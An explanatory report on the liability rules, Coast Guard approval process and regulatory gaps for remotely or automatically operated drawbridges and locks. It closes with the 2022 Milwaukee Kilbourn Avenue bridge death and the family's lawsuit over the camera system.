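# Liability and regulatory barriers to autonomous control of bridges, locks and other safety-critical public infrastructure

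## What a bridge or lock operator does, and who answers when someone is hurt

A movable bridge carries a road, railway or footpath over water on a span that lifts, swings or tilts to let vessels pass. A lock is a chamber with gates at both ends that raises or lowers vessels between two water levels. The operator, usually called a bridge tender on American bridges, commands the machinery and checks that it is safe to move. The owner, typically a city, state, public agency or railway company, manages the structure and is responsible for its operation. Motors and industrial controllers can already carry out the movements, but most of these structures still have a person who gives or supervises the command, partly because of permission rules and the law on who pays for injuries.

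Studies of automation have put the job at opposite ends of the scale. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, gave bridge and lock tenders a 97% probability of computerisation, ranking them 644th of 702 American occupations, where 1st was the least exposed. Microsoft researchers later scored occupations by how useful generative AI was in each, and Fortune (2025) listed bridge and lock tenders second from the bottom, just above dredge operators.

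The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Frey and Osborne, working with machine learning researchers, first labelled 70 occupations by hand according to whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data. They then used a statistical classifier to relate those labels to nine job traits in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and applied the pattern to all 702 occupations. Bridge tending was not among the 70, so its 97% figure is an inference from other jobs. The nine traits cover dexterity, cramped working spaces, creativity and social skills. The trait closest to safety is "assisting and caring for others", which means things like medical attention and emotional support. Frey and Osborne also did not account for regulation or try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost.

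Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with the chatbot Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. For each work activity that appeared often enough, the study multiplied how often the AI completed the task, how often it could handle at least a moderate share of the activity, and how much the activity matters to the occupation. An occupation's score is the sum of these products across its activities. A low score for bridge tenders is to be expected, because a text chatbot cannot lower a barrier. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, pointed out that the study did not cover robots or autonomous vehicles. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a follow-up on Microsoft's workplace assistant, found the same divide in newer data, with figures of 25% or lower for physical-world job families and 40% or higher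 for information work.

Frey and Osborne thought high-risk jobs could be automatable within "perhaps a decade or two", and more than a decade has passed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3,420 bridge and lock tenders in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. Its May 2025 estimate, republished in WageDex's *Bridge and Lock Tenders Salary*, is 3,040, about 11% lower. Estimates for such a small occupation vary widely (4,040 in 2021, 2,720 in 2024), so these figures show little beyond the fact that the job still exists. The official projection for 2034, in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends 53-6011.00*, is 2,800.

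### One bridge opening

A machine would have to take over the steps an operator follows to open a bridge. *Implementation Considerations for Remote Operation of Movable Bridges* (Moses and Costa, 2022) sets out that sequence in guidelines proposed for AASHTO, the association of American state highway departments. The guidelines are for remote operators, but the order is much the same for someone in a cabin on the bridge.

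1. A vessel requests an opening by radio, horn or visual signal, and the operator answers. Sending and receiving the signal is mechanical. Working out how soon the vessel will arrive, and whether it could stop, takes judgement.
2. The operator switches on the warning lights and bells that stop road and foot traffic. This is mechanical.
3. Once traffic has stopped in the right places, the operator lowers the entry barriers, which face arriving traffic, one at a time. The motor does the lowering; the operator judges whether anyone is under the arm.
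4. The exit barriers stay up for the moment, so that people already on the bridge can leave. The operator checks that the span and the barrier areas are empty. This step is all judgement.
5. The operator lowers the exit barriers, again one at a time while watching each arm, and then any heavier barriers the bridge has.
6. The locks that hold the span in place withdraw, which is mechanical. Before commanding a lift, the operator checks the deck a second time, because somebody may have slipped past an arm or been out of sight behind a girder.
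7. On one command the span rises. The control system regulates its speed, stops it at the top, sets the brakes and turns the navigation lights from red to green.
8. The operator watches throughout, with an emergency stop within reach. Pressing it halts all motion, and nothing moves again until someone resets the device and gives a new command. The stop is mechanical, but noticing the reason to press it is not.
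9. To close, the operator first judges that every vessel is clear. The span comes down and locks, the barriers rise in reverse order, and the traffic lights return to green.

Interlocks protect the mechanical steps by blocking one movement until another condition is met. For example, an interlock can keep the span down until the barriers are closed. A conventional interlock of this kind depends on a switch in the barrier or the lock, which does not detect a pedestrian on the far sidewalk.

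Moses and Costa therefore want a further check on the operator's judgement. Before the bridge opens, a surveillance device must confirm that no vehicle or pedestrian is in an unsafe place, and before it closes, that no vessel is. The owner may set up the device as a warning, which leaves the decision to the operator, or as an interlock, which prevents the bridge from moving. The guidelines recommend the interlock. The choice probably also matters in court, since an operator who has overridden a warning is easy to blame.

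How well such devices worked was much less certain. When Moses and Costa surveyed bridge owners, the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's north-east region reported that it had tried motion sensors for pedestrians without success and had gone back to watching the sidewalks on camera. It also called in local tenders on holidays with heavy boat traffic because the tenders felt more comfortable that way, although there had never been a problem. Moses and Costa ended by naming one topic for further research: how to detect people, vehicles and vessels reliably without relying on the tender.

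Designers write some judgements into the control logic in advance, including how to weigh the danger to a ship that cannot brake against other dangers. If the communication link to a remote operator fails, the guidelines require all motion at the bridge to stop, except that a span already opening continues to the top so that the approaching vessel can get through.

### A lock cycle

When a vessel is going up through a lock, the chamber starts at the lower water level with its lower gates open. The vessel enters and its crew handle the mooring lines. The operator then closes the gates behind it and opens valves that let water flow in by gravity from the upper side, raising the vessel. When the water in the chamber matches the upper level, the operator opens the upper gates and the vessel leaves. To lower a vessel, the operator reverses the sequence, using valves to drain the chamber.

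On the common V-shaped mitre gates, water pressure acts as a kind of interlock, holding the gates shut until the levels are nearly equal. The operator has to judge whether the vessel is wholly inside before the gates close, whether anyone is in the water or between the hull and the wall, and whether the lines are running freely. When the water is falling, the operator also has to watch that the boat's stern doesn't catch on the sill, a ledge beneath the upper gates. Stopping means closing the valves, and the water keeps moving while they close, so a late reaction is more dangerous than it would be with an electric brake.

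### Four degrees of automation

In local operation, a tender in a cabin beside the span watches through the window and presses the buttons. In remote operation, a person controls the structure from elsewhere and sees it through cameras. A large example is the St Lawrence Seaway, the Canadian and American waterway between Montreal and Lake Erie. Fontaine and Swift (2022), in *Remote Bridge and Lock Operation*, describe two control centres that handle all the Seaway's vessel movements and structure operations, from stations where one operator can control many structures in turn. The advantages they list include fewer staff and less solitary work. The only disadvantage they list is less interaction with the bridge and the people using it.

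In automatic operation, fixed logic and sensors run the sequence without a person commanding each movement, as when a lock closes its gates, fills and reopens after a boater presses a start button. In autonomous operation, the system itself determines whether conditions are safe and whether to act, using fixed rules or AI. For example, a computer uses predicted water levels to determine when to close the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam.

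Real installations mix these. A remote operator may give a single command and leave the rest to the drive system, so the useful question for any installation is who or what carries out steps 4 and 6 of the bridge sequence.

### Who answers for an injury

If a bridge span lifts with a cyclist still on it and the cyclist falls, the family can sue on several grounds, often together, and a prosecutor may be able to bring criminal charges. The law varies by country and, in the United States, by state.

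The claimant usually sues for negligence, and has to show that someone owed the cyclist a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person in that position would have, and so caused the harm. An operator who skipped the second check is the obvious defendant. The owner may also be negligent, for instance by installing too few cameras or giving one operator too many bridges. Published design standards, even non-binding ones, are evidence of what a careful owner does. Many courts reduce the award if the victim was also careless, for example by riding around a lowered barrier.

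Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The practical reason is that few bridge and lock tenders, who earn a median of $57,700 a year according to WageDex, could pay damages for a death. But the doctrine requires a human wrongdoer. If software alone raised the span, there may be no careless employee, and the victim's family has to argue instead that the owner was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the system.

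Governmental immunity bars or caps damages claims against public bodies and their staff. Because cities and states own so many movable bridges, it can stop a claim that would succeed against a private company. Most American governments have passed statutes that partly consent to lawsuits, often with a cap on damages and a short deadline for giving notice. Many of these statutes still protect discretionary decisions, such as how to spend a limited budget, but give less protection to an employee who failed to carry out a fixed, mandatory duty. As a result, a precise written checklist can expose a city to claims that a vague instruction would not.

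Product liability covers makers and sellers of defective equipment. The defect may be in how a particular unit was built, in its design, or in a lack of warnings. An emergency stop that fails would be a more straightforward case than a detector that misses people in low sun. Bridge control systems tend to combine parts from several suppliers with custom programming, so each company can blame another, or blame the owner for choosing a warning when an interlock was available. Courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

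Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable without proof of carelessness. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and an ordinary drawbridge is unlikely to qualify. Some other legal systems apply it to structures. Under the Dutch civil code, for example, the possessor of a defective structure that endangers people is in principle liable if that danger results in harm. Strict liability is the most convenient rule for a person injured by an autonomous system, because nobody has to work out why the software acted as it did.

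The state brings criminal prosecutions to punish wrongdoing. Prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof than a civil claimant and usually have to show more serious carelessness, although how serious differs between countries. They can charge an operator, sometimes a manager, and in some places the company. An employer or insurer can pay the operator's damages, but the operator has to serve any sentence personally. Courts cannot imprison an automated controller, so automating the job would shift prosecutors' attention to the people who designed, approved or maintained the system, whose individual fault is generally harder to prove.

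### Three kinds of regulation

Unlike liability, which arises after an accident, regulation applies beforehand. Three kinds of regulation are easy to confuse because one project can be subject to all of them.

Design standards govern the equipment. AASHTO's design specifications for movable highway bridges cover the operating sequence and its interlocks, and electrical and fire codes add further requirements. For functions whose failure could injure someone, engineers may also set a safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how rarely the function may fail. The guidelines from Moses and Costa are only a proposal. Their paper carries a disclaimer that neither the Transportation Research Board's executive committee nor the National Research Council's governing board had reviewed or accepted it.

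Some rules specify who must be present, such as the American requirement that a licensed operator be at a reactor's controls. Moses and Costa recommend less strict rules for remotely operated bridges. An operator should finish moving one bridge before starting another, unless the bridges are adjacent and normally open together. An owner new to remote operation should begin with a second tender on site who can intervene. If a sensor fails and someone has to bypass it, control goes back to an operator at the bridge.

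Even a well-designed, well-staffed bridge needs permission to operate. In the United States, the Coast Guard grants it under federal drawbridge regulations, which require bridges over navigable water to open on demand or on an approved schedule. The Coast Guard holds remotely operated bridges to the same requirements, so they must in effect serve vessels as if a tender were present. Railways were the first to obtain permission for remote operation on a large scale, and Moses and Costa report that most Coast Guard districts granted it on the condition that the span stay open for vessels and come down only for trains. A railway can accept that condition because it controls its own traffic. A highway bridge has to stay down for cars and pedestrians most of the day, so the deck must be cleared each time a vessel needs an opening.

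## The United States Coast Guard's conditions for automated drawbridges

Federal law lets an owner run a drawbridge with no tender on it, but only with permission. The *Drawbridge Operation Regulations* (title 33, part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations) generally require the owner to provide the tenders needed to open the bridge safely and promptly. Under section 117.42, however, the District Commander, the officer in charge of a Coast Guard region, may authorize a bridge to operate under an automated system or from a remote location if the owner requests it in writing. The Coast Guard then adds a description of the bridge's full operation to Subpart B of the regulations, which lists individual bridges by state and waterway.

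Each owner has to make a case for each bridge, and the resulting rule applies only to that bridge. Nobody can therefore get a type of control system approved once and install it everywhere.

The regulations define an automated drawbridge as one operated by a mechanism instead of a tender. The bridge must also normally stay open to vessels and close when the mechanism is activated, which describes a lightly used railway bridge. Most highway drawbridges normally stay closed, and it is unclear whether one could count as automated under this wording.

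### What an owner has to show

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Bridge Remote/Automated Operation Request Guide* explains how to apply to operate a drawbridge remotely or automatically. Under one of its two most important clauses, the owner of an approved bridge "remains fully responsible" for operating it in line with the regulations. If the span fails to open, the owner can't satisfy the Coast Guard by blaming the software supplier or the company that runs the data link. This responsibility is to the regulator, and it does not settle who pays damages to an injured person.

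Under the second clause, the bridge must perform all functions "as though a drawtender is on site". The Coast Guard therefore uses a human tender as the standard and mostly compares capability. The owner has to show that the remote operator will see and hear at least as much as a tender at the bridge, but not that the bridge will have fewer accidents. The comparison slightly favors tenders because it assumes they are awake and watching.

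Neither clause appears in section 117.42. The Guide is an explanatory document, so its force comes from the owner's general duties under part 117 and the Coast Guard's power to refuse a request.

An application starts with a navigation evaluation, which covers the types and sizes of vessels, their cargo, how often they pass, and any history of allisions (moving vessels striking fixed objects). The owner also reports how many trains or road vehicles cross each day and describes hazards such as a blind bend. The bridge must already be in sound working order. The owner submits three plans with the request.

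The first is the remote operations plan. The operator's view up and down the waterway must be at least as good as the present tender's, and the operator must be able to hear horn signals, see visual ones and answer each with the same type of signal. The owner lists the radar or other vessel detectors, the equipment for bad weather and the backups for each. The plan also states how many bridges each tender will handle, how long the shifts are, and whether the tender has other duties that could interfere. Controls at the bridge must still work, with all their safety interlocks, when the remote link is down.

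The second is a contingency plan, which specifies who responds to a failure, how quickly they respond, and how long a delay to vessels the owner considers acceptable. The machinery for operating the bridge on site must stay in good order. The rules for individual bridges vary widely on how quickly a tender must return. CSX, a large freight railway, has three hours at its bridges on the Mobile River and Bayou Sara in Alabama, while Norfolk Southern must provide a tender immediately at its bridge near Jackson in the same state.

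The cybersecurity plan follows a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The owner explains how it will identify its equipment and data, protect them, detect intrusions, respond and recover. Some of the plan is an odd fit for a drawbridge. The inventory is supposed to include point-of-sale devices, and the plan includes much about staff laptops and customers' data but little about someone sending a false command to the span.

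For many items in the first two plans, the Guide cites the remote-operation guidelines proposed for AASHTO, including the initial period when a second tender is on site. An owner seeking approval therefore has to respond to those guidelines point by point.

If the District Commander finds that the plan meets the needs of navigation, the Coast Guard publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then issues a final rule. It may first order a trial. A temporary change of up to 180 days needs only an approval letter and a published notice, so many trials last about that long.

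Trials can expose faults in remote operation. Conrail, a freight railway in the north-east, tested remote operation of its Delair bridge over the Delaware River from April to October 2017. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Drawbridge Operation Regulation; Delaware River, Pennsauken Township, NJ*, Conrail found deficiencies in the control centre's procedures, in communication with vessels and in backup equipment. A local mariners' committee raised the same problems in its comments, and the Coast Guard ordered a second trial. The Coast Guard's final rule for the bridge took effect in December 2018, 20 months after the first trial began.

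### Penalties

The Coast Guard can withdraw approval in stages. While the equipment is unreliable, the District Commander may order a tender back to the bridge or suspend the authorization. Under the Guide, a delayed vessel or a failure to operate the bridge safely leads to a civil penalty investigation of the owner. Poor corrective action or repeated violations can end the approval altogether.

The drawbridge statute, 33 U.S.C. 499, sets a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have since raised above $30,000. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The maximum for one violation is small compared with the cost of staff, since covering one post around the clock takes just over four full-time tenders, or about $240,000 a year in wages at the national median. An owner would probably worry more about losing the approval than about an occasional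 fine.

### A railway bridge that closes itself

The Alabama Gulf Coast railway has a lift bridge over the Black Warrior River at Demopolis, Alabama, that stays raised except when a train needs to cross. The bridge was already running automatically when the U.S. Coast Guard's *Drawbridge Operation Regulation; Black Warrior River, AL* (2012) added its operating sequence to Subpart B of the drawbridge regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations.

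1. Track circuits, which use an electric current in the rails, detect an approaching train.
2. The circuits start a warning to vessels. A horn sounds continuously and the navigation lights change to flashing yellow.
3. Infrared boat detectors monitor the water beneath the bridge.
4. If the detectors have found no vessel by the end of six minutes, the span starts down. The horn stops, the lights change to flashing red, and the span takes about two minutes to lower.
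5. After the train has passed, the span rises again unless the circuits detect another train. The lights turn steady green once it is fully open.

The river is usually closed to vessels for 10 to 15 minutes. Railway staff can also operate the bridge from two locked control points beside the track, and the crew of a vessel waiting at the closed span can call the railway by radio or telephone.

This counts as autonomous operation because nobody has to look at the river before the span comes down, even though the rules are short. The Demopolis entry does not specify what the span does when a boat is in the way, but the entry for a similar bridge at Van Buren, Arkansas, does. There the warning lasts ten minutes, and if the detectors find an obstruction under the span, the span returns to its full height until the obstruction has cleared.

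Two other railway bridges on the connected Tombigbee River check for vessels differently. At Naheola, the train stops and a crew member looks for vessels, lets any pass, announces the closing by radio and waits two minutes before lowering the span. At Norfolk Southern's bridge near Jackson, a tender in Decatur, Alabama, gives radio warnings and uses cameras, infrared detectors and a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. If the weather becomes too bad for the remote tender to identify a vessel, a tender has to go to the bridge. The entry for Demopolis, where an infrared beam is used to detect vessels, has no weather condition, and the regulations include no reason for the difference.

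These arrangements suit a railway because it controls its own traffic and can leave the span open. Under the general rules, a vessel approaching an open drawbridge gives a signal and may proceed with caution if it gets no answer within 30 seconds. The track circuits detect the trains, so the boat detectors only have to establish whether something the size of a vessel is in a known place.

A city street bridge has neither advantage, and its detectors would have to find pedestrians as well as barges, which Wisconsin's motion sensors failed to do. Some duties also assume that someone is available to exercise judgement. For example, a tender who learns that an emergency vehicle is on its way must make all reasonable efforts to have the span closed when it arrives. A vessel in distress has a similar claim to an opening. An automated street bridge would need a way to receive both messages and choose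 between them.

### What owners gain

The U.S. Coast Guard has openly acknowledged why remote operation appeals to bridge owners. Its *Drawbridge Operation Regulation; Raritan River, Arthur Kill and Their Tributaries* (2011) described remote operation of a railway bridge between New York and New Jersey as "relief to the bridge owner from crewing their bridge".

CSX has taken remote control furthest on the Gulf Coast. In April 2020 it prepared to move control of four drawbridges to a centre in Mobile, Alabama, with a fifth to follow that autumn. The bridge tenders' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, objected in *CSX's Removal of On-Site Bridgetenders Creates Unnecessary Risks* (2020), which said four operators would handle 11 sections of drawbridge. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Drawbridge Operation Regulation; Bayou Sara, Saraland, AL* (2021) reported that CSX expected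 to add ten more bridges. It also said that, as a rule of thumb, the Coast Guard will consider letting one remote operator control up to three bridges, depending on the vessels, the traffic and local conditions.

That ratio allows a rough estimate of the savings. Three bridges with a tender at all hours need 12 to 13 full-time staff, and one shared remote post needs about four. At the national median wage, the difference is around $485,000 a year, before subtracting the cost of cameras, data links and the control room. Actual savings will often be smaller because many bridges never had a tender at all hours. The Bayou Sara bridge, for instance, opens only on eight hours' notice between 6 p.m. and 10 a.m.

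A bridge owner can also save on tenders by asking the Coast Guard for permission to open only on advance notice. Several railway bridges on the Alabama River require 24 hours. If no vessel has requested an opening for two years, the owner may ask to leave the bridge closed and untended. Both options give vessels worse service, whereas remote operation can improve it. Conrail's Point-No-Point bridge over the Passaic River in New Jersey carries 30 trains a day and opens for a vessel about once every six months. Before 2026, a vessel had to give four hours' notice so that the dispatcher could send staff. Under the Coast Guard's *Drawbridge Operation Regulation; Passaic River* (2026), the dispatcher opens the bridge remotely on signal, with a delay of no more than ten minutes.

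### The Lehigh Valley bridge

A proposal for a busier Conrail bridge, the Lehigh Valley Drawbridge over Newark Bay in New Jersey, shows what the Coast Guard now expects. Each day, about 28 trains cross the bridge and it opens for vessels about four times. U.S. Coast Guard's *Drawbridge Operation Regulation; Newark Bay* (2025), published that November, proposed to let Conrail run it from a dispatch centre in Mount Laurel.

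The stated reason for the proposal was to reduce delays, not to save on wages. The tender on the bridge had to get permission from the train dispatcher in Mount Laurel before each opening, and the Coast Guard considered this a major cause of mariners' complaints. Under the proposal, vessels would deal with the dispatcher directly. The tender at Lehigh Valley also operated two other railway bridges from there, so control of all three would move to Mount Laurel. The dispatcher knows where the trains are, which should help, but also has to run them, and the Guide requires an owner to disclose competing duties of this kind.

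The equipment includes eight camera views, four of the water and four of the railway, along with marine radar, sonar and AIS receivers. Directional microphones and horns exchange sound signals with vessels, and the bridge broadcasts its status by AIS every two minutes. If any camera view, AIS, radio or sound signals are lost, the system counts as failed and staff must be back at the bridge within 60 minutes.

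A trial ran from January 16 to July 14, 2026. PolicyRisk's *NJ Drawbridge Goes Remote* (2025), a summary of the official notice, reports that a tender was to stay on site throughout. Vahey (2026), writing for the American Waterways Operators (AWO), the tug and barge industry's association, reported that a visit to the dispatch centre had removed most of its members' concerns about this bridge. Vahey still asked the Coast Guard to publish owners' operations and contingency plans and the data from trials, and to withhold approval from any bridge with continuing delays until it had gone six months without a delay. The Coast Guard does not seem to have issued a final rule for the bridge so far.

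### Vessels and people on the deck

It is hard to determine whether remote operation has made bridges more dangerous for vessels. Members of the American Waterways Operators (AWO) report what the association calls an "alarming number" of allisions and near misses in which remotely operated bridges closed on vessels with little or no warning. AWO's *PNP Bridge Remote Operation Comments* describes a 2022 case in which CSX's Mobile River bridge closed on a towing vessel with seven barges and caused significant damage. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Drawbridge Operation Regulation; Mobile River, Hurricane, AL* (2022) made remote operation of a CSX bridge on that river permanent from August that year. In October 2026, The Waterways Journal's *AWO Expresses Remote Drawbridge Safety Concerns* reported the association's objections to a proposal to let CSX run five drawbridges in Mississippi and Alabama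 remotely.

None of this gives an accident rate, and bridges with tenders on site have accidents too. The records are also incomplete. A guest editorial in The Waterways Journal pointed out that vessel operators have to report an allision with a bridge to the Coast Guard, but not a near miss. The towing industry has set up its own programme to collect near-miss reports. The association represents companies whose vessels are at risk, and the union represents workers whose jobs are at risk, so both have good reason to notice failures. Still, the Coast Guard could publish the findings of its trials at little cost, and this would show whether equipment that matches a tender on paper also matches one in use.

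The Guide contains much less about people on the deck. It requires a clear view of the waterway and of the space under the bridge, but not of the road or sidewalk. It does not require owners to address the empty-deck interlock that Moses and Costa recommended. Maintenance workers are the only people on the bridge whom it specifically requires owners to protect. This follows from the Coast Guard's job, since Congress gave it authority over drawbridges to keep waterways usable, and the test for approval is whether a plan meets the needs of navigation.

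The rules could arguably be read more broadly, to cover people on the deck as well as vessels. Clearing the deck is one of a tender's functions, so a bridge that performs all functions as though a tender were present should also clear the deck. The penalty for failing to operate a bridge safely is not limited to accidents involving vessels. The rule for Point-No-Point and the proposed rule for Lehigh Valley also require cameras that show both the vessels and the bridge. But those are railway bridges, where cameras on the deck would mainly show trains. An owner could also complete every item in the Guide without explaining how anyone would spot a cyclist.

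Other bodies regulate some of what the Coast Guard does not. On railway bridges, the Federal Railroad Administration regulates worker safety. Its *Repealing Outdated Railroad Workplace Safety Requirements and Making Other Improvements* created a procedure for approving alternative ways of protecting bridge workers if they are at least as safe. On road bridges, a federal manual sets standards for traffic signals and gates, and AASHTO's specifications cover the design of the machinery. No agency seems to review a remote or automated road bridge on behalf of pedestrians before it starts operating, as the Coast Guard does on behalf of vessels. The city or state that owns the bridge decides where the cameras go and how many bridges one operator watches. A lawyer may be the first outsider to examine those decisions, as happened after a pedestrian died on a Milwaukee drawbridge.

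## The Milwaukee drawbridge death and the lawsuit over its cameras

On 15 August 2022, a city employee in a bridge house on Water Street in Milwaukee raised the nearby Kilbourn Avenue bridge while Richard Dujardin was walking across it. Dujardin, 77, was a retired journalist from Providence, Rhode Island, who had come for a conference with his wife, Rose-Marie. They were on their way to Mass, and she was ahead of him and got across. He was hard of hearing, and he was looking at an iPad, according to the medical examiner's report described in Walsh's *Kilbourn bridge tragedy*. The two halves of the bridge tilt upward from the middle, and as the deck steepened he grabbed the side rail. He held on for one to two minutes before he fell to the pavement and died.

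Sources disagree about how far he fell. The medical examiner estimated 71 feet, and the Associated Press' *Man vacationing in Milwaukee dies in fall from drawbridge* gave about 70. Witnesses in FOX6 News' *Elderly man dead after Kilbourn Avenue bridge fall* estimated about 25 feet, and the family's lawyers later wrote "over 20 feet". Nobody seems to have explained the difference.

The city had run about half of its 20 movable bridges remotely for decades. Staff at Water Street controlled seven of them. The Coast Guard's rule of thumb is three per remote operator, although some of the seven seldom open and only one is supposed to move at a time. The Department of Public Works told TMJ4, a local television station, that the operator was in his fourth year and had carried out hundreds of openings. City procedure required him to check two camera views before raising the span.

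What he saw on them is unknown. Urban Milwaukee's *Family of Man Who Fell From Bridge Plans To Sue City* reported that the cameras showed live video without sound and stored nothing. "We have no way of verifying what the operator saw," Alderman Bob Bauman said at a committee hearing that September. In CBS 58's *Milwaukee officials face questions following man's death on Kilbourn Avenue bridge*, officials said all the cameras were working at the time. The lack of sound may also have mattered, because Rose-Marie was shouting at her husband to go back, and a tender in a cabin on the bridge might have heard her.

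It is also unclear exactly when Dujardin passed the traffic gates, and city officials declined to speculate. The family's lawyer, Jay Urban, told TMJ4's *I-Team* that every witness he had spoken to said Dujardin was past the gates when the bridge began to rise. If a jury thought he had ducked under a lowered gate, it could reduce the damages or award none.

Prosecutors brought no charges, but their decision leaves open the question of negligence. District Attorney John Chisholm said in FOX6 News' *Milwaukee Kilbourn bridge death; no criminal charges to be filed* that there was "no evidence of criminal wrongdoing" by the operator or anyone else. Urban said the prosecutors had also noted blind spots in the camera coverage, and officials did not dispute this when the station asked.

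An operator on site can make the same mistake. Earlier in 2022, a tender working at the Royal Park Bridge in West Palm Beach, Florida, raised the span with a woman on it, and she fell to her death. Two deaths can't show whether remote operation is more dangerous. But Milwaukee considered putting a tender back on every bridge after Dujardin's death, and the Florida case is a reason to doubt that this alone would solve the problem.

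### The claims against each defendant

The family sued in Milwaukee County Circuit Court on 12 August 2025, three days before Wisconsin's usual three-year deadline. Urban & Taylor's *Complaint* (2025) names seven defendants, plus placeholders for insurers the lawyers had not yet identified. Everything in the table below is an allegation. The lawyers allege the same faults against all four companies that worked on the bridge, so the table divides those faults according to each company's job.

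| Defendant | Role | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| City of Milwaukee | Owner of the bridge and employer of the operator | Knew or should have known that the video was poor and unreliable; replaced cameras without checking that the new ones suited the system; failed to inspect and maintain it |
| The operator | City employee at Water Street | Did not see Dujardin before raising the span; did not notice him hanging from it and lower it again |
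| Bloom Companies | Lead consulting engineer | Put the cameras on existing utility poles half a block away; used no video specialist |
| HNTB | Engineering subcontractor to Bloom | Made the same design choices jointly with Bloom |
| Edward Kraemer & Sons | General contractor | Failed to supervise and inspect the installation |
| Town & Country Electric | Electrical subcontractor | Overloaded the cables or reused old ones, so that the picture deteriorated and froze |
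| Liberty Insurance Underwriters (Ironshore) | Bloom's liability insurer | Nothing careless; Wisconsin allows a claimant to sue a liability insurer directly |

The claims against the engineers go back to 2004, when the city hired Bloom to study the bridge for a renovation. The bridge had turrets built for tenders to watch the road and the river. According to the family, Bloom and HNTB advised the city to mount the cameras on utility poles instead, rejected new poles, and assumed without checking that the cameras could pan and zoom. Contractors installed the system in 2007 and 2008 and connected it to old monitors at Water Street. The family's lawyers quote the project specifications as requiring a way to "be sure the spans are clear of pedestrians", which shows that the designers had at least considered the danger.

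The allegation about camera placement has better support so far than the one about frozen video. According to the lawyers, the operator told police that the distance and angle of the cameras, the dark bridge and certain lighting made pedestrians hard to see. Dujardin was wearing a dark suit, and the bridge is dark green. The complaint also describes years of lagging and frozen video, but it does not allege that the video froze at 12:05 that day, and without a recording that would be hard to prove.

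The family says the city installed much better cameras after the death. Courthouse News could not reach the city to confirm this (*Widow says Milwaukee’s faulty cameras led to drawbridge death*, 2025). Even if it is true, courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so might lead owners to put off repairs. If the defendants deny that better cameras were feasible, the family could still use the new cameras to show that they were.

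The plaintiffs' lawyers mainly allege negligence, and they allege it against every defendant. They claim both that the cameras kept the operator from seeing Dujardin and that the operator was negligent in not seeing him. American procedure allows inconsistent claims like these. If the jury finds that the picture was good enough, the operator looks careless, and if it finds that the picture was bad, the blame falls on the people who designed and maintained the system.

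The family's other theory is based on Wisconsin's safe-place statute, which requires employers and owners of public buildings to provide "safety devices and safeguards for the protection of employees and frequenters", as quoted in FOX6 News' *Milwaukee Kilbourn bridge death, man's family files civil lawsuit* (2025). A frequenter is roughly anyone lawfully on the premises who doesn't work there. The statute sets a higher standard than ordinary care, but it covers unsafe conditions and not careless acts, so it fits a bad camera system better than an operator's lapse. The family also has to show that the defendant knew of the condition or had time to discover it. The defendants can question whether a street bridge counts as a public building. The engineers and contractors can add that they neither owned the bridge nor employed anyone on it in 2022.

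The family is seeking punitive damages from the companies, but it isn't seeking them from the city or the operator because of the statute on claims against municipalities.

### Caps, immunity and deadlines

Section 893.80 of the Wisconsin Statutes, in the version the Legislature published in July 2026, caps what any one person can recover from a city at $50,000 and bars punitive damages. The cap also covers city employees acting in their jobs, and suing the operator as well as the city does not double it. A spouse's claim for loss of companionship has its own cap, so the estate and Rose-Marie could probably together collect about $100,000 from the city and the operator, however large the verdict.

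The cap does not apply where another statute provides its own remedy against the city, and the family could argue that the safe-place statute does so. That argument would be difficult, because Wisconsin courts have treated the statute as setting a standard of care, not as creating a separate right to sue.

Another Milwaukee death shows how much a cap can limit a payment. In September 2025 a police officer answering a call to check on a woman's welfare did not see her lying in an alley and drove over her. Jannene reported in Urban Milwaukee in June 2026 that the city attorney considered the city "legally culpable". The woman's estate had asked for $21.3 million. The city paid just over 1% of that, $250,000, which was the maximum under a different cap.

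The city may not have to pay even the capped amount. The same statute bars suits over "legislative, quasi-legislative, judicial or quasi-judicial functions", and Wisconsin courts have extended this immunity to most discretionary acts by officials and employees. In 2019 the state's supreme court voted four to three to keep the immunity in a case about a child who drowned on a city-run outing, but declined to apply it to that case, as Axley's *Discretionary Immunity Dodges a Bullet* explains. According to an article from the State Bar of Wisconsin, courts apply the immunity inconsistently and are unclear about what it covers.

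Two exceptions look relevant to the bridge. One covers fixed duties, which lawyers call ministerial, and the instruction to check two camera views looks like one. That instruction may protect the operator, though, because if he checked both views and saw nobody, he did what it required. The other exception covers known and obvious dangers. In a 1977 case, a park manager knew that a public trail ran inches from a 90-foot gorge but neither put up signs nor told superiors, and the court held the manager liable. If operators had complained to the city for years about the camera picture, the family has a similar argument, and those complaints would probably be the most useful evidence the lawyers could find in the city's files.

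The cap does not protect the companies, because a state appeals court held in 1995 that an independent contractor is not the city's agent for this purpose. A contractor can still claim its own immunity, and Wisconsin courts once granted it fairly readily. In 1996, an appeals court held that the engineering firm Strand was immune from a claim over a fatal crash at an intersection beside a bridge it had designed. Under the test from that case, the government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, and the contractor must have followed them and warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

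The state supreme court made this harder in 2013. A property owner had sued Musson Brothers, a road contractor, over flood damage during a street project. The court reasoned that broad immunity for contractors would "vastly expand the doctrine", according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2013). A contractor must now also show that it was carrying out a decision for which the government itself would be immune. One example, from a 2017 ruling summarised by the National Law Review, is choosing one project design over another.

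Under these tests the builders have a better defence than the engineers. Kraemer and Town & Country can say that they put the cameras where the specifications required. Bloom and HNTB wrote those specifications, and will presumably answer that the city chose among the options and approved the result. The complaint seems written with this in mind, since it describes the city as relying on its paid consultants.

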